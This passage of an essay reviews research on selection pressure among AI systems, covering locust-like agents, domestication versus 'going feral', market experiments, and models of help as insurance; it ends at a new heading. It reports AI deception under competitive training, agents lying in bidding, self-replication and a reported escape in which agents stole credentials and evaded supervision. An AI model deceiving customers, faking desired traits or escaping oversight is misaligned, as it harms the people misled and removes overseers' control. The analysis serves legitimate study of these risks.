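Reckless agents have an advantage in a race because they can act while others are still thinking. Greenblatt suggests that a rush to launch space probes could disadvantage people who want to reflect before acting, and make it harder to set up safeguards everywhere. But caution is often useful. In the models of investment discussed earlier, a trader who bets everything on one outcome eventually loses everything, while a more careful one survives. Whether caution is a handicap depends largely on who bears the risk. Careful agents will end up controlling the future if reckless ones ruin only themselves, but caution may not help if reckless agents endanger everyone.

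Dai's post describes a game in which caution loses even though nobody takes a risk. At most one of two players can win, and they value the outcomes differently:

| | A wins | B wins | Both lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Value to B | 0 | 3 | 0 |

A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button. If A presses it, there is a 60 per cent chance that A wins and a 40 per cent chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same options, with a 60 per cent chance of winning if B presses the button. If both pass, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

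If B gets a turn, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth only 1.5, so B will press. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing is worth 1.8 to A and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders and B wins without acting.

No other outcome would be better for both players, and B isn't a locust. A loses because A would much rather see B win than see everyone lose, while B doesn't care whether A wins or everyone loses. A has the same button but can't copy B's indifference. Easy negotiation can prevent disaster and still give everything to the less scrupulous side, so the game is a counterexample to Carlsmith's hope only if one expects too much of agreement.

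Greenblatt replied that if people had almost completely solved alignment, those who care about long-run resources would be dividing a nearly fixed total, with a few exceptions. He accepted that strategy-stealing could fail in other ways. Dai thought that war, or even the possibility of it, made the exceptions important. Ground rules could remove some of these exceptions. A ban on violence would presumably cover pressing a button that might destroy the other player, or threatening to press it, but it is less clear that it would cover a dangerous experiment on someone's own property.

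Christiano was less concerned about recklessness, because he thought it much easier to cause human extinction on purpose than by accident. In reply to his essay, Dai argued that an AI system that defers to its users will go along with their mistakes, while a less obedient rival exploits them. Dai also argued that users may not understand a complicated strategy well enough to approve it. Christiano answered that they needn't understand every step. They could ask the AI system to make them money and keep them in control of it. This would let people copy strategies they couldn't have invented, if the system can tell what they would count as remaining in control.

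### The 20 per cent estimate

Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition, at least from agents with locust-like values. In a comment on the talk, Greenblatt asked why Carlsmith expected locusts to burn so much. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defence beats attack in space in most respects, and concluded that leaving locusts entirely unrestrained might lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value.

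The arithmetic is simple. It treats the loss as total if attack has the advantage and as zero if defence does:

$$0.2 \times 100\% + 0.8 \times 0\% = 20\%$$

Both extremes are debatable. Strong defences protect whatever an agent already holds, and the locusts are agents too. If they reached 10 per cent of the unclaimed resources first and wasted them, the expected loss would be 28 per cent. If instead the locusts destroyed only half of what others had when attack had the advantage, and took nothing when it didn't, the loss would be 10 per cent. The figure is a quick personal estimate that depends almost entirely on the 80 per cent.

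Distance is the main reason to expect defence to win. In 2026 Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours presented an analysis of war between galaxies by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away. A laser fired from there would arrive without warning, but its operators would see their targets as they were 2.5 million years before the shot, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit stars and the solar collectors around them, but would almost certainly miss small habitats that kept changing course. Missiles could correct their aim on the way, but at nine-tenths of the speed of light they would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from their launch, and the defenders would only need to push them slightly off course. Invaders who wanted to settle would have to brake, which would make them easy to see.

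Defenders have these advantages only if they have prepared. An efficient civilisation might build collectors around its stars, but that would make it an easy target. Scattering everything into small moving habitats would make it safer but less efficient. People might therefore lose value to locusts without ever fighting them. Carlsmith also worries about an arms race in which locusts enjoy building weapons and have no wish to stop. The prospect of losing more than they gain may deter prudent rivals from war, but it won't deter an attacker who likes using up resources, so defences against locusts have to physically stop an attack as well as make it unprofitable.

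The argument from distance is also much weaker near Earth. Objects orbiting the Earth are so close together that a laser beam can travel between them in a fraction of a second. If locust-like agents arose before anyone had left the Solar System, the defensive advantage between galaxies would come too late to help. Carlsmith has met many people who are confident that defence wins in space, and their confidence surprises him.

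Greenblatt still thinks people would need serious safeguards if defence turned out to be weak, and also while they don't know whether it is. He therefore disagrees with Carlsmith less in practice than the 20 per cent figure suggests.

Greenblatt adds vacuum decay, a danger that no local defence could stop. Empty space may be only temporarily stable, and if someone triggered a change to a lower-energy state, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that anyone could ever trigger this deliberately at about 25 per cent, but describes it as very unlikely with the resources of the Solar System. If it is possible, an agent with a tiny share of all resources could destroy everyone else's, and people with good values would gain nothing by copying the method.

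## Whether AI systems evolve, and what experiments show

The competitors in the arguments so far are imaginary. Whether real AI systems could come to resemble them depends on whether those systems undergo selection and, if so, on who or what determines which ones multiply.

Hendrycks began the present dispute with a 2023 paper arguing that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions in a competitive economy, because firms and governments will adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals. He expects those agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by morals, since selection has mostly produced selfish animals. Animals mainly help relatives or those likely to help them in return. He doubts that kinship or reciprocity would still restrain AI systems once they surpass humans in every kind of thinking.

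### Breeding and going feral

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet a breeder who mates only the gentlest puppies of each litter produces gentle dogs, such as spaniels. Hendrycks had set aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because he thought it had little theoretical importance, a view Godfrey-Smith also held. Boudry and Friederich reply that the distinction greatly affects what a population evolves into, even if it may not affect whether the population evolves.

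Boudry and Friederich judge whether something is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. Cats are a borderline case, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are a clear case so far, because humans have decided what to build, test and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly altered copies of itself that then competed. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people breed fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. But Boudry and Friederich expect AI systems to become selfish in the way animals are only if the systems "go feral", which means that they copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money. They agree with Hendrycks that the danger would then be grave.

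However, a market might breed something that none of the breeders wants. Boudry and Friederich respond with the examples of aircraft and nuclear power. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. Critics of nuclear power once predicted that competition would erode its safety standards, yet it became one of the safest sources of energy. Regulation helped in both industries. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, because a reactor fails in a few well-understood ways while a general-purpose AI system could fail in many more, and because engineers can't see clearly how neural networks work. They reply that breeders knew nothing about genes for most of history, yet their crops never began to seek power, although the occasional potato variety turned out to be poisonous.

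The aviation example supports a narrower conclusion than they draw. Passengers die in crashes, so they have a strong reason to avoid a dangerous airline. A customer who hires a cheaper bookkeeper loses nothing when the humming stops. Competition protects what buyers care about and can observe, but much of what people fear losing to value erosion matters to people other than the buyer.

A capable AI system might also work out which traits its breeders want and fake them. Boudry and Friederich think this objection is circular, because only a system that is already selfish would have a reason to hide its selfishness. This works as a reply to Hendrycks, because selection would have to build up the deceit over many generations without the designers reacting. It does not cover models that pick up bad aims in training, and Boudry and Friederich say they have set such cases aside.

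### The argument over evolvable AI

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels draw almost the same distinction. In their "breeder" scenarios, humans set the criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios selection arises by itself in an open environment. An example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, and then parasites of those parasites, without anyone selecting for them.

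Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about how close current AI is to an ecosystem. The main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see it "edging closer" to an ecosystem. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points out that humans chose the tests, which are standard sets of coding problems, so humans still decide what counts as success.

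Müller and colleagues also think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers select cows for milk, which has no effect on whether the farmer can control the cow. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, and humans control other species because they are more intelligent. Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer, which has become far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control. That shows only that skill in one narrow task is compatible with control. A general agent that can write code and use the internet could resist its owner in ways that a chess program can't, if it had a reason to.

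When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and alter the model. Müller and colleagues argue that even if the developer selects for docility, a platform may later select for whatever keeps users engaged or gets past its filters, and markets may reward speed over safety. Boudry considers this to be breeding by many people, as when thousands of medieval farmers produced different crops. He grants that systems humans select for engagement may do harm, just as cigarettes do, but he attributes the harm to human motives such as profit.

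This concession matters more for value erosion than the dispute about the word "blind". Under domestication, a human makes each choice, but that doesn't give anyone control over where the choices lead. Tobacco companies competed for smokers, and the product that won was one few smokers would have chosen for themselves in advance. If AI systems come to serve growth at the expense of everything else because profit-seeking owners kept picking the ones that did, the loss is the same as if the systems had gone feral.

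Boudry published a short version of his criticism in the journal PNAS in July 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request, and in which models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledged that this behaviour is not yet a result of evolution. As Hintze pointed out, perfect copies add no variation, so to evolve, a self-copying model would also need a way to produce heritable differences.

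Boudry's next essay, *What Does AI Want?*, argues that today's AI systems have been under total domestication for as long as they have existed. One reader objected by citing the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By the reader's account, the agents stole credentials and kept moving their control system between public services over a weekend. This isn't evolution, because nothing in the account involves variants spreading at different rates over generations. But escaping supervision is half of going feral, so the domestication can no longer be called total.

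The two sides are much closer on what to do. According to a news release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the trio's main recommendation is "absolute and complete" central human control over the reproduction of AI systems. That would be a very large exception to a permissive framework. Boudry distrusts their appeal to precaution, which he blames for avoidable deaths where it held back nuclear power and a vaccine. Yet he too would ban the release of self-replicating agents. He accepts their warning that imperfect attempts to wipe out such agents would favour the ones that are hardest to kill, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria, and he expects a long arms race like the one with computer viruses. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) add that regulators can't act on the difference between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns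 it into measurements. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, because a model that cannot evolve alone might evolve as part of a larger system of agents.

### Selection without a selfish agent

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a different reason for calm. It traces wants to the fact that living things must keep feeding and repairing themselves or die. Natural selection has given animals likes and dislikes that help them survive. For example, an animal that dislikes bitter berries spits them out before the poison can kill it. Language models don't have to maintain themselves in this way. They produce text for other people and take their goals from a user's request, so in Heylighen's view they lack any drive to preserve themselves, dominate others or compete for resources.

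Boudry makes a similar point about deceit. A moth with false eyes on its wings benefits its genes by deceiving birds, he argues, whereas a language model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. This is hard to reconcile with a competitive market. If a firm tries two versions of a sales agent and keeps the one that sells more, a version may be kept because it successfully misleads customers. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who observes that selection in AI development operates on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and that whole systems do not face pressure to survive. But a model's traits are stored in its parameters, so selection among parameters is enough to carry a trait forward.

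Selection for growth also doesn't need an agent that wants to grow. The fund that outgrew the choir's trustees had no urge to survive; its managers reinvested because they were instructed to. If Heylighen is right, AI systems won't suffer or scheme for their own sake, which would be very good news. But even among systems without drives, the ones whose instructions make them spread could still become the most common. The title of Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao's 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science* states a related thesis: *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*.

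### Twenty agents in a market

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up a case that allowed selection but not strategy. Each run had 20 agents, all using the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), with new numbers every round.

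Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the "accuracy" market, it paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the "token" market, it paid no fine for wrong answers but paid one unit for each token (word fragment) it wrote. An agent went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The experimenters then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to a new agent with 1,000 units.

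No agent had access to the payment rule, feedback or memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts had no access to the rule either. So if behaviour changed in a consistent direction, no agent could have planned it.

There was also a neutral condition without money, in which the experimenters removed two random agents each round and replaced them with altered copies of other random agents. Prompts still varied and passed from parent to offspring, but success had nothing to do with who left offspring. Each condition had ten runs, and the averages were:

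| | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Under either market rule, a typical founder was on course for bankruptcy in the fifth round. It lost about 215 units a round in the accuracy market, with 37 per cent accuracy, and 209 in the token market, with 309 tokens per answer. By the end, the average agent in the accuracy market earned about 70 units a round. In the token market, selection had reduced the average agent's loss to 60 units a round, but the agent was still unprofitable because the 160 tokens it used per answer cost more than the answer paid.

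The prompts that survived in the accuracy market told the agent to work step by step and double-check its calculations. Those that survived in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the token market's ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. On average, the leading lineage made up 93 per cent of the final population in the token market, 47 per cent in the accuracy market and 32 per cent in the neutral condition.

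The neutral condition, which had no selection, suggests a bias in the rewriting itself. Claude seems to make the instructions more elaborate when it varies a prompt, and accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. That rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but if it is real, about half of the improvement in the accuracy market would have happened without selection. The collapse in the token market is stronger evidence for selection, which had to work against whatever bias existed. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four market changes to selection, but they could not distinguish the fourth, the rise in token use in the accuracy market, from the neutral result.

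In an earlier experiment, from 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a game of giving over ten generations. In each generation the better half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after taking advice from the survivors. Pilgrim and colleagues report that cooperation grew among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shrank among those built on GPT-4o, and showed no reliable increase with Gemini 1.5. Without a neutral condition, Vallinder and Hughes could not tell whether cooperation spread because it helped agents survive or because Claude tends to write more cooperative strategies each time it is asked. Still, the difference between models means that the same competition can lead to more cooperation or less, depending on the kind of agent that enters it.

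### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the token market because it is a correlated trait, meaning one that changes together with another because both depend on the same underlying mechanism. The market did not reward wrong answers or penalise right ones. But a language model gets more sums right when it writes out its working, which takes tokens. Across the 1,751 agents in all three conditions, token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82, and it was about as high within each condition, so the link comes from the model rather than the market.

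The Price equation shows how selection on one trait moves the other. Let t be an agent's token use and y its accuracy, and suppose that an agent's success w depends only on tokens, falling in a straight line, so that w = k − bt. The covariance term of the equation then gives

$$\Delta\bar t = -\frac{b\,\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\bar w}, \qquad \Delta\bar y = -\frac{b\,\mathrm{Cov}(t,y)}{\bar w}$$

and dividing one by the other gives

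$$\Delta\bar y = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(t,y)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)}\,\Delta\bar t = r\,\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_t}\,\Delta\bar t$$

where r is the correlation and σ the standard deviation of each trait. The strength of selection, b, has dropped out. With r at 0.82, every standard deviation by which selection lowers token use takes accuracy down by 0.82 of a standard deviation, even though accuracy has no effect of its own on success.

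This extends the earlier argument about humming bookkeepers, which treated each trait's competitive disadvantage separately. A trait that is no disadvantage in itself can disappear because it is correlated with one that is. Suppose an assistant's patience and kindness both come from the same habit of attending to people. A market that charges for every minute would then select against kindness along with patience, even though no one charged for kindness itself. Correlation can also protect a trait. If kindness went together with noticing mistakes, a market that paid for careful work would also spread kindness. The experiment doesn't show which kind of link is more common, since the experimenters chose a link that researchers already knew about.

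Correlations can also break. An agent with a calculator would get every sum right in very few tokens, so the token market would no longer make it worse at arithmetic. Pilgrim's agents had only a tool for submitting answers, and the experimenters had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode. Human designers constantly look for ways around such trade-offs, so a correlation found in one model may not hold in the next.

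The experiment has other limits, most of which Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge. They used a single model, and they tuned the task and the rewriting instruction in a pilot. The agents never traded or talked to one another. The market also paid in full for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten, which few customers would do if they checked. Pilgrim and colleagues reply that in some fields customers can't or don't check, and that nearly every real AI system faces pressure to use fewer tokens.

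In the debate about domestication, the experiment counts as breeding by Boudry and Friederich's test, because humans set the payments and decided which members of the population could reproduce. Yet the population became less useful, which nobody had selected for. A breeder who looked at accuracy would have noticed at once and changed the rule. The experiment is therefore good evidence that human control over reproduction is not enough to keep a population useful, though it does little to show that attentive control would fail.

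### Training and self-revision

People often cite two other experiments as evidence that competition corrupts AI, but neither had a population in which some agents displaced others. In the Price equation, the covariance term measures selection, while training, self-revision and Claude's bias in rewriting prompts all belong in the second term.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories, with 1,024 real examples of each for training and another 1,024 for testing. For each example, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, "text feedback", the model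 also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version.

After training with text feedback, Qwen's posts won 57.5 per cent of contests against those of its untrained self, and Llama's sales pitches won 55.9 per cent. In a check with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. El and Zou used GPT-4o to look for harmful content in the messages, and this is the share it flagged before and after training with text feedback:

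| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populism | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging harm | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The models did worse in nine of the ten comparisons, despite instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, a material the product description never mentioned. Another raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

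The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. That is a real deterioration, but most posts still contained none. Some of the other headline figures, for sales and elections, pair the gain from one model or training method with the harm from another. The results also vary in how well they fit the idea that models trade honesty for success. Qwen misrepresented products more often but gained almost nothing in sales, winning 50.5 per cent of contests. Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. How training on popularity affects honesty seems to depend on the model and the task, much as the direction of cooperation did in Vallinder and Hughes's game.

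In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents reflect on how a bidding session went and then rewrite their own instructions. In each session, two agents bid for a contract, each with a private profile of its true abilities, costs and deadlines. A client that saw only their public statements picked a winner, and an auditor that saw everything counted the false claims. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor. The study tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, in 50 bidding scenarios.

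When the instructions did not mention deception, agents won between 2 and 10 per cent of bids before revision and between 20 and 48 per cent after it. The share of turns containing a falsehood rose for every model, from 64 to 78 per cent for GPT-5. According to the paper's subtitle, "deception wins", but the agents already made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions before any revision, compared with 90 to 98 per cent afterwards. Competition therefore made frequent liars lie somewhat more, rather than corrupting honest agents, of which there were hardly any.

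Ying and colleagues also told some agents to revise themselves towards honesty. Among these, Gemini won every contract, with falsehoods in only about 40 per cent of its turns. But Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with under four for agents revising freely. Ying and colleagues interpret this as showing that honesty takes more rhetorical effort, but they define the measure as a count of distinct falsehoods. In nine new scenarios, agents revised towards deception did better than those revised towards honesty. Qwen, for example, won every contract after revising towards deception and 67 per cent after revising towards honesty.

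Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning that once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can displace it. Testing that would require adding a few honest agents to a population of deceivers and running enough rounds to see which strategy spreads. Their agents rewrote their instructions only once. The agents also had no returning customers and no reputation that a broken promise could damage. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation may miss the long-run effects of reputation, which are the main reason to be honest in many real trades.

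Selection can still act on changes that come from self-revision or training. If firms whose sales agents mislead people make more sales, rivals may copy the agents or go out of business, and a change that began in one system would spread through the market. El and Zou provide some evidence for the first step, since real people preferred the trained pitches. They didn't test whether people preferred the misleading pitches in particular, or whether buyers came back.

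### From 25 rounds to the long run

Pilgrim's populations changed a great deal quickly. The accuracy market produced only about 19 new agents per run, on average too few to replace its original 20. Selection on prompts can therefore be fast when variants are easy to produce, and it can shift a trait that no one was watching. Both would matter a great deal in a real economy of AI agents.

Extrapolating the curves would be a mistake, though, because accuracy can't rise much above 94 per cent or fall much below 10, and none of the experiments ran long enough to show whether a population settles, splits into several types or reverses. The experiments also held the environment fixed, whereas in practice customers complain and developers replace their models. Boudry says that firms respond to reports of deceptive behaviour by retraining against it, and he cites the policy writer Will Rinehart's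 argument that competition to release models has produced better alignment tools. Such responses could slow the drift or, if firms correct only what customers notice, shift it to behaviour that nobody checks.

It is also unclear whether any of these experiments changed what an agent values. In Pilgrim's markets, the underlying model stayed the same throughout, and only its instructions changed. An agent instructed to be silent will be quiet, but it would be odd to say that it has come to value silence. Value erosion could still occur through instructions alone, as with the fund that must reinvest, because the effect then depends on what the instructions direct resources towards. But instructions are much easier to change back than an agent's values.

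None of the three designs lets wealth accumulate in the way the argument for drift requires. Pilgrim's population stayed at 20, and an agent with a fortune got no more computing or offspring than another in the top five. An agent that spent only on growth would have had no special advantage. A closer test would let agents own money, buy copies of themselves and choose how much to spend on a task their first owner cared about but the market didn't reward, then measure whether that spending persists.

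Pilgrim and colleagues could run a simpler test with what they already have. They could move the final population of silent calculators into the market that fines wrong answers and run another 25 rounds. If accuracy returned about as quickly as it fell, the loss would not be lasting. The collapse would look more like a response to bad incentives, which people could reverse by changing the incentives.

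## When humans decide which AI systems multiply

As long as AI systems need people for chips, electricity, money and repairs, people influence which systems multiply. People can stop paying to run a population of silent calculators if they dislike what it has become. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat humans kindly because they would need human help to survive.

Dependence alone doesn't favour kindness, though. Suppose one line of AI systems improves public health, and a healthier population builds more data centres. If every AI system can use those data centres, the helpful line has used its own resources on a benefit that its rivals share, and it falls behind, just as the choir's fund does. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) found that help can still spread, mainly when it acts as insurance.

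### Help as insurance

In the model, AI lineages compete. Each consists of many instances, which are fixed amounts of computing that share software and infrastructure. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment and lasts about three months to a year. In each generation, an instance either provides a service to humans or puts everything into its own growth. The inherited trait is f, the fraction of a lineage's instances that help. Lo and Zhao call helpful instances "aligned", but the word describes only their behavior, not their goals.

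In a normal generation, a self-directed instance leaves m copies. A helpful one leaves m(1 − c), because helping uses a fraction c of what it could have reinvested. With probability p, a shock such as a fault in the shared software or a power failure instead strikes the whole lineage at once. Instances then leave copies only if something restores them. The lineage can restore h_A copies per instance by itself. Humans restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, and each instance they restore leaves another h_H copies. So s measures how accurately humans target their help. At s = 1 they restore only helpful instances, and at s = ½ they don't distinguish between the two types.

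Because growth compounds, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth, which is also what the Kelly rule maximises for investors:

$$I(f) = p\,\log\big[h_A + (1-s)h_H + f(2s-1)h_H\big] + (1-p)\,\log\big[m(1-cf)\big]$$

The first bracket is the average number of copies per instance after a shock, and the second is the average in a normal generation.

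In one of the paper's examples, shocks come in 5 per cent of generations, help costs 10 per cent, and m is 2. Humans restore only helpful instances, at one copy each, and lineages can't restore themselves. A lineage's size is then multiplied by f in a shock and by 2(1 − 0.1f) otherwise:

| Instances that help | Growth factor, normal generation | Growth factor, shock | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
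| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.71 |
| 25% | 1.95 | 0.25 | 1.76 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.50 | 1.78 |
| 75% | 1.85 | 0.75 | 1.77 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.75 |

The lineage that never helps leaves the most copies on average, 1.9 per instance against 1.83 for the lineage in which half of instances help, but the first shock wipes it out. The lineage that always helps survives every shock intact, but gives up more copies for protection than it needs to. Long-run growth is highest when half of instances help (f = 0.5). This equals p/c, the frequency of shocks divided by the fraction of copies an instance gives up by helping. Over 200 generations, the half-helpful lineage typically becomes about 28 times as large as the fully helpful one, but less than three times as large as the one in which three-quarters of instances help. Selection therefore removes the extremes much faster than it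 settles on the best level of helping.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion paper, gives a simpler version of the same idea. It describes an environment that rewards finishing a task in 80 per cent of generations and good conduct in the other 20 per cent. Copies that choose wrongly leave no offspring. A copy that always chooses the task is right 80 per cent of the time, while one that chooses the task with 80 per cent probability and good conduct otherwise is right only 68 per cent of the time. Yet the lineage that mixes its choices grows fastest, because the other dies out the first time good conduct is rewarded.

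Both results depend on failures that hit a whole lineage at once. If failures hit instances one at a time, each lineage would grow at its average rate, and in the example the lineage that never helps would win.

### How accurate people must be, and how dependent AI must remain

When people give helpful systems no reward in normal times, the favoured fraction is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{1-p}{2s-1}\left[(1-s) + \frac{h_A}{h_H}\right]$$

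or zero if this is negative, and one if it is above one. The formula holds for s above ½. If people don't distinguish at all, selection favours no help. The term p/c is the value of help as insurance. The rest is protection that a lineage gets without helping, either because people restore the wrong instances or because the lineage repairs itself.

Setting f* to zero gives the two thresholds. If lineages can't repair themselves, selection favours some help only when

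$$s > \frac{(1-p)c + p}{(1-p)c + 2p}$$

In the example, people must target their help with more than 74 per cent accuracy. At 90 per cent accuracy, the favoured fraction is 38 per cent instead of 50. If people target perfectly, help disappears once the ratio of a lineage's own repair capacity to human capacity, h_A/h_H, reaches p/((1 − p)c), or about 53 per cent.

If shocks come in only 2 per cent of generations, people need about 86 per cent accuracy, and AI systems stop helping when their capacity for self-repair reaches about 20 per cent of human capacity. More reliable AI systems therefore gain less from helping, because they rarely need rescuing.

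These figures apply if a lineage's instances choose independently whether to help, so that some are always helping when a shock arrives. But copies of one model may all act alike. Selection then favours either full help or none, and in the example it favours full help only while self-repair stays below about 16 per cent of human capacity.

People can also reward helpful systems in normal times, with money or computing. If the extra reward makes up for what an instance gives up by helping, a helpful instance does at least as well as a self-directed one in every generation, and selection favours full help. The insurance matters for help that goes unrewarded in normal times.

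### Three ways to lose the advantage

A lineage could spend its resources on its own backups instead of on helping humans. In the example with 95 per cent accuracy, a unit of resources spent on help yields nine units of restoration after a shock. If self-repair yields less than nine, about 45 per cent of instances help, which takes about 4.5 per cent of the lineage's output. If self-repair yields more than nine, no instance helps, and the lineage spends the same 4.5 per cent on its own repairs. The change is abrupt because self-repair has constant returns in the model. Help would decline more gradually if later backups took more resources than the first ones.

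Even without better technology, an AI population can grow too large for human help to keep up. If people can restore only a fixed total number of copies after each shock, doubling the number of AI instances halves the help available to each. In one simulation, self-directed instances leave 1.5 copies in normal generations, and self-repair restores half a copy per instance after a shock. AI numbers keep rising, and help eventually disappears for good. When self-repair restores only three copies per 10,000 instances, shocks repeatedly reduce the population, and help returns each time. This result assumes that repair is limited, as a technician's time is. One software patch can fix every copy, so a larger population wouldn't reduce the benefit to each.

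People may also leave the checking to others. Lo and Zhao divide humans into those who make the effort to check which systems help and those who help all systems alike, and assume that children inherit their parents' habit. If everyone benefits equally from helpful AI, the people who check have fewer descendants and gradually disappear, and so does the advantage AI systems get from helping. If checkers keep some of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only once enough people do it. A few checkers can't make helpfulness worthwhile for an AI lineage.

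This is the least convincing of the three, because people don't rely on inherited habits to inspect food or aircraft. A government can tax everyone to pay inspectors, and Lo and Zhao accept that institutions may change the outcome. The inspectors' accuracy would still have to exceed the threshold.

### Some help, but not enough

Selection favours the level of help that is best for AI growth, and nothing makes that level sufficient for humans. In the model, the human population grows at the rate

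$$g_H = \gamma + \Lambda\,[f b - (1-f)d]$$

where γ is its growth without AI, b the benefit from helpful activity, d the harm from self-directed activity, and Λ the influence of AI, which rises with the number of AI instances per person. If that influence can grow without limit, humans need f to be above d/(b + d). Suppose the harm is half as large as the benefit. Then at least a third of AI activity must help humans, but with shocks in 2 per cent of generations and a 10 per cent cost of help, selection favours at most a fifth. If AI can also outgrow humans without their assistance, the human population eventually shrinks to nothing, although AI systems never stop helping altogether.

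Lo and Zhao's crucial assumption is d, that self-directed AI harms humans, but they don't model how. If property rights are secure, a system that ignores people might not harm them, and they would then survive however little it helped them. It could still harm them by raising the price of land and energy, which would most endanger people who own nothing.

Complete dependence protects humans in a different way. If AI lineages can't repair themselves, and a smaller human population can repair less, then a human decline makes each shock more destructive to AI. AI numbers then fall, which reduces the harm to humans and lets them recover. Humans may decline repeatedly, but they don't die out.

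When AI can repair itself, luck may decide whether the human population grows or declines. Lo and Zhao ran two simulations from the same starting point. In one, five shocks in the first human generation held AI numbers down while the human population and its repair capacity grew, and the favoured level of help rose above what people needed. In the other, there was only one shock, AI numbers grew too fast, and humans declined towards zero. Help reached the required level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of 1,000 such runs.

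Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they considered illustrative, assuming that AI systems couldn't repair themselves. Selection favoured enough help for humans in 2.4 per cent of combinations when people offered only restoration, and in 36 per cent when they also gave rewards worth a fifth of an instance's normal output. These percentages aren't probabilities, because nobody knows the real ranges, but the difference suggests that rewarding help is a much better strategy than relying only on AI systems' need for restoration.

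### Selection by imperfect tests

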